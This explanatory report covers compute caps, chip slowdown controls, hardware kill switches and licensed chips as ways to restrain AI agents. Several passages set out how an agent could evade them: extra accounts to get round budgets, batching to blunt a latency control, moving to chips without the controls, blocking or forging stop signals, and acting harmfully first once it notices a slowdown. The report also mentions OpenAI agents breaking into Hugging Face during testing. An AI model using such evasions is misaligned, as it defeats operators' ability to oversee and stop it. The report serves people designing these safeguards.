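In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026 (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each model got one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

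A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. Four other models solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget before producing a verified proof.

Epoch then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with two problems and about $20,000 in the original test. Epoch also varied the agent's set-up and tried some problems more often than others, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from larger budgets and how much from extra tries. Epoch says that the extra attempts are not a benchmark result.

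The costs of individual solutions give some evidence of how much a cap restricts an AI. Each solution to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so a $300 cap would have ended all of those runs before they succeeded. The ten successful attempts on the original two problems cost at most $271 each, so a cap of $300 or more would not have affected them. More money did not help with most of the remaining problems, which went unsolved in 172 attempts.

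Other groups have since solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Failure under a $300 cap is therefore poor evidence that AI cannot solve a problem. But because these groups used other methods, their solutions do not show whether a larger budget would have helped the model Epoch tested.

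### Measuring success against budget

A better comparison keeps the model and its tools the same and changes only the budget. One way to do this is to give every attempt a large budget and record how many tokens each successful attempt used before succeeding. Those records show which attempts would also have succeeded under any smaller cap.

AISI and the security company Irregular studied how the token budget affects an AI's success at hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points.

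Because of this pattern, a mild cap would do little to restrict the AI. Halving the budget from 50 million to 25 million tokens would lower the success rate only from 30% to about 25%. To bring it back to 5%, the operator would have to cut the budget by 96%. A spending cap would also have to be low, because AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never reached $60.

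Severe caps restrict long tasks. AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's hacking tasks, the leading models' horizon rose from about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI says that without the lower cap, models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon from these tasks.

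AISI also built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack successfully. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a token budget below that would have stopped all of them. A hardware cap alone would only have delayed them, because an agent running at 40 tokens per second uses 30 million tokens in less than nine days.

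The effect of a cap also depends on the kind of work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger computing budgets than usual on five tests outside hacking. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in half of those attempts it learned after each answer whether it was right.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
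|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Caps may still restrict what an AI can do in the two software tests. The gains there were small, but the usual budgets were already large and were increased less than twofold. AISI's July report gives a gain of about 25% on these tests when the budget grows from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

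On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. So a token cap would hardly affect how well a model answers medical questions, and the same may be true of other dangerous or valuable knowledge that a model can simply recall.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points for models that were told whether their answers were right and by 8.3 points for those that were not. Access to feedback therefore affects how much a larger budget helps.

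These averages should be read with some caution because the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varies widely between models. An attempt also counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, so the measured score could never fall as the budget grew.

The method may also overstate how much a cap restricts an agent that knows about it. An agent with 50 million tokens has little reason to save them, so its record doesn't show what it would have done with 5 million. Ye and Tan tested agents that knew their limits, in pairs that wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. One version had a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and received regular updates on what remained. The other had no token limit and up to six rounds.

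The limited agents used 90% fewer tokens on average than the unlimited agents, 3,461 instead of 34,606. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for the unlimited agents, a difference small enough to be chance. The unlimited runs varied enormously in length, so a few very long ones probably account for much of the reduction. The cap removed a lot of waste with little loss in performance, which is good for ordinary work but less welcome for safety, because an agent could use fewer tokens on harmful work in the same way.

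### How a fixed cap loosens

Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same ability with less calculation. Researchers express this as effective compute, the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, a cap of C allows after t years what would have taken this much compute at the start:

effective cap = C × gᵗ

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the effective cap doubles every 12 × log 2 ÷ log g months, which is about 7.6 months for g = 3 and 4.6 months for g = 6.

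Nobody knows g precisely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The common figure of about threefold a year comes from this estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study.

Later estimates of algorithmic progress are higher and less certain. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected estimates whose error ranges ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its writer, Anson Ho, guessed tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found a median of about tenfold, but describes this method as quite unreliable. The Machine Intelligence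 Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on subjective weights for different levels of ability.

The estimates vary partly because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon score too highly on a test for it to measure further progress. The estimates also measure different things. MIRI asks how quickly developers can match an existing ability, which is often easier than reaching it first. For example, they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early model made this way, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute.

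Algorithmic progress may weaken low caps more slowly than high ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains came from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold in ten years, or 1.35-fold a year. But the experiments used small models, and Ho notes that the results for large ones depend on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude.

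| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Effective cap doubles every | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, very small models | 28 months | 2.5-fold |
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 12 months | 8-fold |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI, rounded | 7.6 months | 27-fold |
| 6-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 4.6 months | 216-fold |
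| 10-fold | Epoch AI, Ho's guess | 3.6 months | 1,000-fold |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 2 months | 216,000-fold |

The European Union's AI Act sets a fixed threshold of this kind, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer may still train and sell the model, so the threshold does not cap computing power. A similar American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

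The AI Act came into force in August 2024. If efficiency has tripled each year since, a model that would have taken the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to train at that time took about 9 × 10²³ by October 2026, less than a tenth as much. If efficiency has grown tenfold each year, it took about 7 × 10²².

The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves. To keep covering the same abilities, it would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in many smaller developers. An unchanged threshold would still cover the largest developers. Their training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so more of their models exceed the threshold each year. But models with the abilities that originally worried legislators can be trained with too little compute to be covered.

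A threshold on training compute also misses capability gains after training. On AISI's hacking tasks, a larger token budget raised the leading models' time horizon about sevenfold with no change in their training compute.

A fixed budget per task also becomes less restrictive as models improve. With the cap held at 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that time horizons in hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A cap in dollars weakens further as running a model gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone make running a model about three times as efficient each year, and cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers lower prices further. At that rate, Epoch's $300 would buy at least as much as $900 did a year earlier. An operator who wants a budget to stay equally restrictive has to retest it with each new model.

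### What task budgets miss

Token budgets restrict long tasks most, but a harmful action can be short, as the deletion at PocketOS was. A budget of 5 million tokens, enough for perhaps one hour-long task, would also cover roughly 60 to 1,000 one-minute tasks. For this reason, *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, keeps budgets separate from permissions, so an agent with enough budget for an action still needs permission to take it.

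Budgets do limit repetitive waste. Ye and Tan report, second-hand, that in late 2025 two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. A limit of $100 a day would have kept the loss to $1,100.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed overruns from the public bug reports of 21 projects. The most expensive cost about $2,150. Khan looked for projects with such problems, so the collection shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

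Many agents hand parts of their work to other agents, and a shared budget can fail when they do. Suppose 20,000 tokens remain and five agents check the balance at the same moment. Each finds enough for a 15,000-token job and starts, so together they use 75,000. In Khan's experiment, agents running in parallel without protection against this error exceeded the cap in all 30 trials. When a lock made each agent check and deduct in a single step, none of the 30 trials exceeded it.

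Another solution is to subtract each new agent's share from its parent's budget. *Concordat* (2026), a system for controlling how agents work together, does this, but an early version accepted negative amounts. A parent with 100,000 tokens could assign −50,000 to a new agent and end up with 150,000. The developers fixed the error in the next version.

A cap is harder to enforce across separate accounts. A model supplier can enforce one on its own servers, where the customer's programs cannot bypass it, but Khan notes that such a cap cannot cover several suppliers at once. Ten accounts capped at 2.5 million tokens each allow 25 million in total. Khan's cases are programming errors, but an agent trying to evade its budget might open accounts on purpose if it had a way to pay.

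Splitting the work can make an agent less effective. McFadyen and colleagues found that several short attempts were a worse substitute for one long attempt on tasks where the agent builds on its earlier work than on question-and-answer tests. But an agent could save notes and continue from them in another account. McFadyen and colleagues used a similar method within a single attempt, replacing the agent's earlier history with a summary whenever the history grew too long.

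Even a correctly shared budget can overrun, because the monitor usually receives a request's token count only after the request has finished. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a 40,000-token budget had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. Concordat reduces this problem by limiting each response to the tokens left in the budget.

A program can also reserve the most a request could cost before sending it, then release the unused part. This is safer but ties up budget, and Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. Reserving budget this way is also unreliable for models that reason at length before answering, because suppliers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the usual output limit may not cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying first on the supplier's own limits on reasoning.

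A cap on computing can cause harm by stopping an agent partway through a task. If an agent switches off a firewall to install an update and runs out of tokens before switching it back on, the cap has worked as intended but the network is left unprotected. *Agent libOS* acknowledges a related problem in its own accounting, which may fail after an action has already taken effect outside the system, and correcting the accounts does not reverse that action.

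Operators can reduce this risk by checking before each multi-step operation that the remaining budget covers every step, including those that restore normal conditions. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10 to 15% of a shared budget in reserve for coordination and unexpected use. If an agent switches off something as important as a firewall, a separate program with its own timer should switch it back on, so that restoring it doesn't depend on the agent having tokens left.

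## Can a chip slow down a running AI?

An agent that had switched off a firewall could still finish its work and switch the firewall back on if the chip slowed the agent down instead of stopping it. Graphics processors can already lower their clock speed to save power, but this slows every program on the chip. In July 2026, Ma, Forzani, Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff proposed adding four controls to the chip's memory system, which would slow AI work by up to 80% and most other programs much less. They tested the controls only in simulation, and nobody has yet built a chip that includes them.

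### Prefill and decode

A language model first processes the prompt many tokens at a time, a phase called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. Both phases consist mostly of multiplying the model's parameters by numbers that represent the text.

A chip that does 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and reads 2 terabytes per second must do 150 FLOP per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. At one byte per parameter, decode in a single conversation does only 2 FLOP per byte, so the circuits are busy little more than 1% of the time. If the chip reads each parameter from main memory only once, prefill of a 4,096-token prompt does about 8,200 FLOP per byte, so arithmetic takes much longer than reading.

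To avoid reading the same data repeatedly, the chip keeps copies close to the arithmetic circuits. The L2 cache is a small, fast store that serves the whole chip. Each of the chip's cores, which do the calculating, also has a smaller and faster store called shared memory.

Prefill uses the same data many times, so it needs room in the cache and fast delivery from it. Decode reuses little data, so a smaller cache hardly affects it. But each delay in fetching data slows decode, because the chip has little other work to do while it waits.

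### The four controls

The first control reduces the space in the L2 cache. The cache can store each piece of data in any of 16 slots, called ways, and the control closes some of them to new data. Data already in a closed way stays readable, so the slowdown builds up as the program moves on to other data and the chip has to fetch more from main memory.

The second control adds latency (delay) by holding each request to the L2 cache for a fixed number of the chip's clock cycles. During prefill, the chip can usually switch to another calculation while a request waits, but during decode it has too few other calculations ready.

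The third control caps how often the L2 cache responds. A counter releases one credit every few cycles, and each response uses up a credit.

The fourth control acts on the shared memory in each core. This memory has 32 sections, called banks, each with its own port, and all of them can be used in the same cycle. The control groups the banks and makes those in each group take turns, so fewer ports work at once.

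The team measured speed as 1 divided by running time. At the deepest setting, each control leaves one-eighth of the original resource or makes the delay eight times as long:

| Control | Deepest setting | Prefill speed lost | Decode speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cache ways | 2 of 16 ways open | 80% | 3% |
| Added cache latency | 8 times the normal delay | 3% | 80% |
| Cap on cache responses | One-eighth of the normal rate | 66% | 19% |
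| Fewer shared-memory ports | 4 of 32 ports | 63% | 17% |

An 80% loss leaves one-fifth of the speed, so a 24-hour job takes 24 ÷ 0.2 = 120 hours, or five days. A 3% loss adds about 45 minutes to the same job.

Most jobs contain both phases. A 24-hour job with 18 hours of decode and 6 hours of prefill would take about 96 hours with added latency alone, and about 49 hours with fewer cache ways alone. With both controls it would take roughly 120 hours, if neither weakens the other. An operator who doesn't know a job's mix of phases would therefore want to use both controls.

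Combining controls that slow the same phase helps less. If two controls that each halve the speed acted independently, together they would leave a quarter of it, but most of the pairs the team tested left more. The few pairs the team singles out for leaving less than a quarter all involve slowing the main memory, which none of the four controls does.

The team rejected some simpler methods. Cutting the clock of the chip's internal network to one-eighth reduced prefill speed by 87% and decode speed by 59%, but clock cuts affect other programs more broadly. Another way of shrinking the cache was unreliable because shrinking it further did not always make the chip slower.

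### Hardware cost and settling times

The four controls resemble circuits that chip designers already use. Intel processors, for example, can restrict a program to part of the cache so that it doesn't crowd out more important programs.

On the simulated chip, the control on cache ways needs 5,120 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The control that adds latency needs 10,680, the cap on responses needs 10,400, and the control on shared-memory ports needs none. A flip-flop takes a few dozen transistors, so the flip-flops for the three controls that use them need about a million transistors, or roughly 0.002% of the about 54 billion on the real chip. This estimate leaves out the other logic that the controls need, but their share of the chip's transistors would probably still be tiny.

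Each control switches on within one cycle, but the program's speed takes longer to settle. Prefill speed settled after about 5,000 cycles with fewer shared-memory ports and after 5,000 to 7,000 cycles with the cap on cache responses. At the chip's clock speed of 1,410 MHz, that is 3.5 to 5 microseconds.

Reducing the number of cache ways took the longest to settle, about 80,000 cycles. Ma and Forzani convert this to about 50 milliseconds, but at 1.41 billion cycles per second it is about 57 microseconds. The mistake doesn't weaken their conclusion, since the control works almost a thousand times faster than they state. They give no settling time for added latency because their measure doesn't fully show that slowdown while the calculation is running.

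### What the simulations covered

The team used Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a graphics processor cycle by cycle, and set it up to resemble NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020. The losses in the table come from two matrix multiplications, one typical of prefill and one typical of decode.

To check whether the results apply more widely, the team simulated the main operations of three models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, and added up the operations' running times. The prompts were 4,096 tokens long, and decode served 128 conversations at once. The overall pattern was the same for all three models, which is good evidence that the two multiplications were representative. The totals are still estimates, because the team did not run a complete model on the simulated chip.

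Added latency would probably slow an agent with a long history by less than 80%. During decode, attention, the operation that relates a new token to the earlier ones, was far less sensitive to added latency than the matrix multiplications were. This had little effect on the total because attention took up only a small part of the running time. But attention time grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, which averaged 2,048 tokens in these simulations. An agent with 100,000 tokens of history would spend about 50 times as long on attention for each new token and the same time on the matrix multiplications, so attention would take up a much larger share of its running time.

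The team also ran six programs unrelated to language models, taken from NVIDIA's code samples. They covered scientific computing, graphics and data format conversion. The three cache controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the AI work. The same was true of the control on shared-memory ports, except with FDTD3d, a calculation on a three-dimensional grid that also relies on shared memory. By contrast, switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly every program.

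The test covered only six sample programs, and the controls don't target AI specifically. They slow any program that uses memory in a similar way to AI, so a scientific program built around large matrix multiplications might be slowed as much as prefill is. They would also slow a harmless AI service as much as a dangerous agent on the same chip.

### Making up for the lost speed

Five chips running at one-fifth speed can together do as much work as one chip at full speed. An agent with access to more chips could therefore make up for the slowdown if its work can be divided among them. It could also move to a chip without the controls.

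Chips without a built-in off-switch or remote slowdown would remain common for years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and classes both of these as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would need another 4 years to spread widely enough.

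Ma and Forzani claim that software cannot get around their controls. They argue that the programs they tested were already highly optimised and adapt to the hardware automatically, so there is little room for improvement after a cut. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by having a skilled programmer or an AI try to recover the lost speed.

The team's own results suggest one way to weaken the latency control. As the number of tokens the chip processed together rose from 128 to 4,096, added latency slowed decode less, while the other three controls slowed it more. The changeover came between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Software that combines more conversations could therefore weaken the latency control, and so might a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. An operator could respond by switching on the other controls, but would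 first have to notice the change.

An agent could also switch to a smaller model. Ma and Forzani count this as a success because the smaller model is less capable, but the success may not last. *The Price of Progress* estimates that running a model gets three times as efficient each year. At that rate, better algorithms would make up for a fivefold slowdown in about a year and a half.

A slowdown also leaves the original model's abilities intact. An agent running at 40 tokens per second would need about nine days to carry out the attack on AISI's simulated company network, and about six weeks at one-fifth of that speed. The extra time would help defenders only if they knew an attack was under way.

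### Slowing or stopping

A full stop prevents an agent from doing anything more on that chip, but it also interrupts every other program there and can leave work dangerously half-finished. Ma and Forzani favour slowing because operators often can't tell whether an agent is a threat, and they can make a slowdown mild or severe depending on how suspicious they are.

Slowing a chip could limit what an AI agent does while people decide whether to stop it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor at OpenAI alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the chip ran at one-fifth of its normal speed during those 30 minutes, the agent could do only as much work as it normally does in six.

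If the alarm was false, the slowdown would still prevent 24 minutes of useful work, almost as much as the 30 minutes an immediate stop would prevent. The main advantage of a deep slowdown over a stop is that users still get answers, though slowly, and an agent can complete a step that would be dangerous to interrupt.

Slowing an agent gives little protection against short actions. An agent that writes 40 tokens per second needs 2.5 seconds to write a 100-token command that deletes a database, and 12.5 seconds at one-fifth of the speed. Hardly anyone could step in during the extra ten seconds. The agent may also notice the slowdown, realise that it is under suspicion, and take its most harmful action first. Slowing is better suited to long tasks that have triggered an uncertain alarm. If a single further action could do serious damage, the operator should stop the agent at once, preferably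 with other equipment ready to keep essential services running.

A severe enough slowdown effectively stops an AI. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its performance. A 24-hour job would then take 100 days.

A stop can also affect less than a whole chip. According to Axios, Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials that the agent needs. This spares other users of the chip, but it is a software control, and the claim that it works against an agent trying to evade it comes from the company.

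The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop or shut down their systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, its lead sponsor, says that the bill also requires the ability to throttle them, or slow them down, but the draft of 13 July 2026 lists throttling only among the measures that the Department of Homeland Security must consider requiring. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The draft does not require controls inside the chip, so a company could comply with software alone. The bill was still in committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

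### Deciding when to act

A slowdown or a stop works only if someone or something notices the danger. Ma and Forzani leave this problem to others but mention two possible solutions. A circuit on the chip could classify the model's behaviour, though this would require a much better understanding of how models work inside. Alternatively, a trusted outside authority could send a signal.

Current monitors miss many attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Over ten trials, the monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. A chip that slows down only when this monitor signals it to would have run at full speed throughout those 20 attacks.

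OpenAI gives a more encouraging example. In July 2026, its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and the company says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day earlier. If staff had immediately slowed the agents by 80%, the agents could have done less in that day than they normally do in five hours at full speed. But OpenAI made its claim about the monitor after the break-in, when it already knew what to look for.

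Legal triggers can miss cases too. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the department order a slowdown or shutdown after a "covered incident", which excludes anything that happens in structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Hugging Face break-in began inside such a test. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who should trigger AI kill switches, what they should shut off and when their use is justified.

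### Getting the order to the chip

When someone orders a chip to slow down or stop, the chip must be able to distinguish a genuine order from a forged one. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, April 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a circuit that can disable or slow a graphics processor when it receives a 64-byte message from a trusted monitor outside the chip.

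The circuit uses a secret key stored on the chip to check that the message is genuine and unaltered. Without the key, an agent has practically no chance of producing a valid message, but it might still record a genuine one and send it again later, for example to undo a stop. A replay counter prevents this by letting the circuit reject messages it has already accepted.

The check takes about 1,376 cycles, which would be about one microsecond at the A100's clock speed. Forzani estimates that the circuit would occupy less than a millionth of the chip's area. Software running on the chip, including the operating system, has no interface for switching the circuit off.

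Forzani tested the circuit in designs for two small open graphics processors, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, where it accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched correctly between its states. The tests used circuit descriptions detailed enough for engineers to develop a chip from, but not a manufactured chip. The control on shared-memory ports has reached the same stage. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), another Princeton thesis, designed and evaluated a circuit for it.

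The secret key is an obvious target. The monitor needs the same key as the chip, so an agent that breaks into the monitor could send valid messages, including one that lifts a slowdown. If many chips shared a key, anyone who extracted it from one chip could control them all. Giving each chip its own key would limit the damage, but someone would have to store and protect thousands of keys.

An attacker may not need the key. Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an AI or a person could try to block the signal on its way to the chip. A chip that slows down only when it receives a signal keeps running at full speed if the signal never arrives. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

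## Can chips be made to stop unless permission is renewed?

A licensed chip needs its licence renewed to keep running, so if someone blocks all messages to it, it stops when its current licence runs out. Chipmakers could probably build this from ordinary circuits, but the detailed designs exist only on paper. The bill closest to becoming law in the United States would make companies track AI chips, which would not stop the chips from running.

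### From signature to shutdown

Licences rely on digital signatures, which use a pair of keys. The private key creates signatures, and the public key can only check them. A regulator or some other issuer keeps the private key, and the chip holds the public one.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a licence as a small file. It contains the identity number of one chip, the licence's own serial number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. The chip handles it in four steps:

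1. At start-up, the chip looks for a licence in its memory. It checks the signature, compares the identity number with its own, and checks that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before.
2. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the permitted cycles to a counter.
3. The counter falls as the chip runs.
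4. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Until it has one, it does no calculations.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz, that is about 8.2 days of running. Halving the clock speed would make the licence last 16 days, but the chip would do no more work in total.

An agent running on the chip cannot write itself a licence, because it does not have the private key. To stop the chip, the issuer only has to withhold the next licence. This matters because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place, as Petrie points out in the 2025 paper on embedded off-switches. Engineers call this kind of mechanism a dead man's switch, and the foot switch added to the Therac-25 is another example.

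A licence applies to a chip, whatever program the chip is running. If renewals are automatic, a chip running a dangerous agent will keep getting new licences until somebody notices the danger and tells the issuer which chips to refuse.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares chip licences to the product keys that unlock software. CNAS (2024) notes that some companies already use such licences for hardware. Ansari gives the example of Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of Intel's processors. These products show that the mechanism works with ordinary customers, who have much less reason to attack it than a smuggler or a hostile state would.

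### One program or thousands of circuits

Petrie developed the 2024 design from two reports published that January, one by CNAS and one by RAND. RAND was looking for technical features that could exempt chips from export controls, according to the subtitle reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Such an exemption would give chipmakers a commercial reason to add licences, because they could sell to customers they now have to turn away.

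The 2024 design puts the licence check in the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, so manufacturers could deliver it as an update, even to chips they had already sold. Petrie estimated three months for a first working version and six for a more robust one.

The design needs three security features. The chip must run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. It must reject older versions, because those would not check for a licence. It must also record used licences in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. NVIDIA's documentation suggests that its H100 chip has all three features, but Petrie could not tell how much protected memory is free and guessed tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence permanently uses one bit, licences would have to run for at least 18 days each for 100 bits to last five years. A chip without enough memory could instead send the issuer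 a request containing a random number and wait for a signed reply.

Petrie's 2025 design uses this exchange of random numbers in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. The block generates a random number, the chip's owner passes it to the issuer, and the issuer returns a licence valid only for that number. The block then raises its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the operation it controls. Every allowance also starts at zero when the chip is switched on, so a stolen chip that loses power needs new licences.

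According to Petrie, each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use fewer than 400 million transistors, which is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

The number of blocks is the main defence. Suppose an attacker has a 99.9% chance of bypassing any one block without damaging the chip. If the chip needs all 10,000 blocks and the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of unlocking the chip is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

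That calculation fails if all the blocks contain the same mistake. An error in the circuit that checks signatures would let an attacker get past every block at once, a common-cause failure like the one in the Therac-25's software. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types of block, including one that uses no cryptography. This type shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and each licence answers a request for 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an attacker could know half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the 25 or so unknown bits in the next request would then take about a year at one guess per second.

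The attacker could be much faster if each wrong guess triggers a new request. The attacker would then know each requested bit half the time and guess correctly half of the rest, getting it right with probability 3/4. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million, and 1.8 million guesses at one per second take about three weeks. Longer delays or more secret bits would fix this, but the example shows why Petrie's design needs outside review before anyone relies on it.

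| | Firmware licence (2024) | Embedded off-switches (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement point | One program in the firmware | Thousands of separate circuits |
| Chips it could cover | New chips and chips already sold | New chips only |
| Main assumptions | Sound firmware and protected memory | No path around the blocks and no flaw common to all of them |
| Main weakness | One flawed firmware version, or a physical attack on one part | Years of work by chipmakers before it protects anything |
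| Status | Design | Design |

### Weekly or hourly?

If licences last a week, chips can keep running for up to seven days after the issuer refuses renewal. Hourly licences reduce that to an hour, but if the issuer's servers fail for more than an hour, every licensed chip stops, including those doing harmless work.

The table shows this trade-off for chips that run constantly, have evenly spread expiry times and request a new licence only when the old one expires.

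| Licence length | Longest run after a refusal | Average run after a refusal | Chips stopped by a six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 25% |
| 1 week | 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.6% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 0.8% |

Renewing licences early protects chips from short outages without letting a refused chip run longer. If a chip with a weekly licence renews when half the time is left, an outage of less than three and a half days won't stop it. A refused chip still runs for at most seven days, provided each new licence replaces the time left on the old one. In Petrie's designs, a new licence adds to the chip's remaining allowance instead, so the issuer would have to limit how much each chip can accumulate.

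Owners could also save up licences. Someone holding ten unused weekly licences for a chip could run it for ten weeks after the issuer stopped signing. Petrie suggests making chips prove they have used their earlier licences before they get more.

For the embedded version, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, delivered by satellite or hand-carried storage devices if the network fails. Licences of that length suit a slow emergency, such as the discovery that a widely used training method produces dangerous models. Even an hourly licence would expire far too late to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

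Frequent renewals also create a route for data to leave a data centre that has no network connection. Petrie estimates that a chip's random numbers take up about 10 kilobytes, so 100,000 chips would send out a gigabyte at every renewal. Encrypted data looks random too, so an inspector could not easily tell whether other data was leaving with the numbers.

### Tampering with the chip

A chip's owner can attack it on a laboratory bench in ways that an agent running on it cannot. Ansari sorts attackers into three groups. Companies that want to avoid fees or reports would mostly look for software flaws. Well-funded groups could disturb the chip's voltage while it checks a licence, hoping to make it skip the check. States could cut into a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be too expensive even for them. A state would do better to plant a flaw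 during design or manufacture, so that every chip in that production run has it.

Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits to counter the last threat. To prevent editing, the 2025 design relies partly on the smallest features of modern AI chips being too fine for common editing tools.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block once designers add protection against voltage attacks and against secrets leaking through power use. Leaks matter less than voltage attacks, because Petrie's main type of block holds only a public key, which isn't secret. Detectors for voltage attacks would take up space, but even if they doubled the size of the blocks, the blocks would fill only 1% of an H100.

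Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough if breaking it costs companies and non-state groups more than complying, and if a state's tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. Petrie likewise aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. That is a sensible goal for preventing large training runs, but an agent needs far less hardware. A thief who unlocked eight chips by hand could run many models on a single server.

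### Whoever holds the keys

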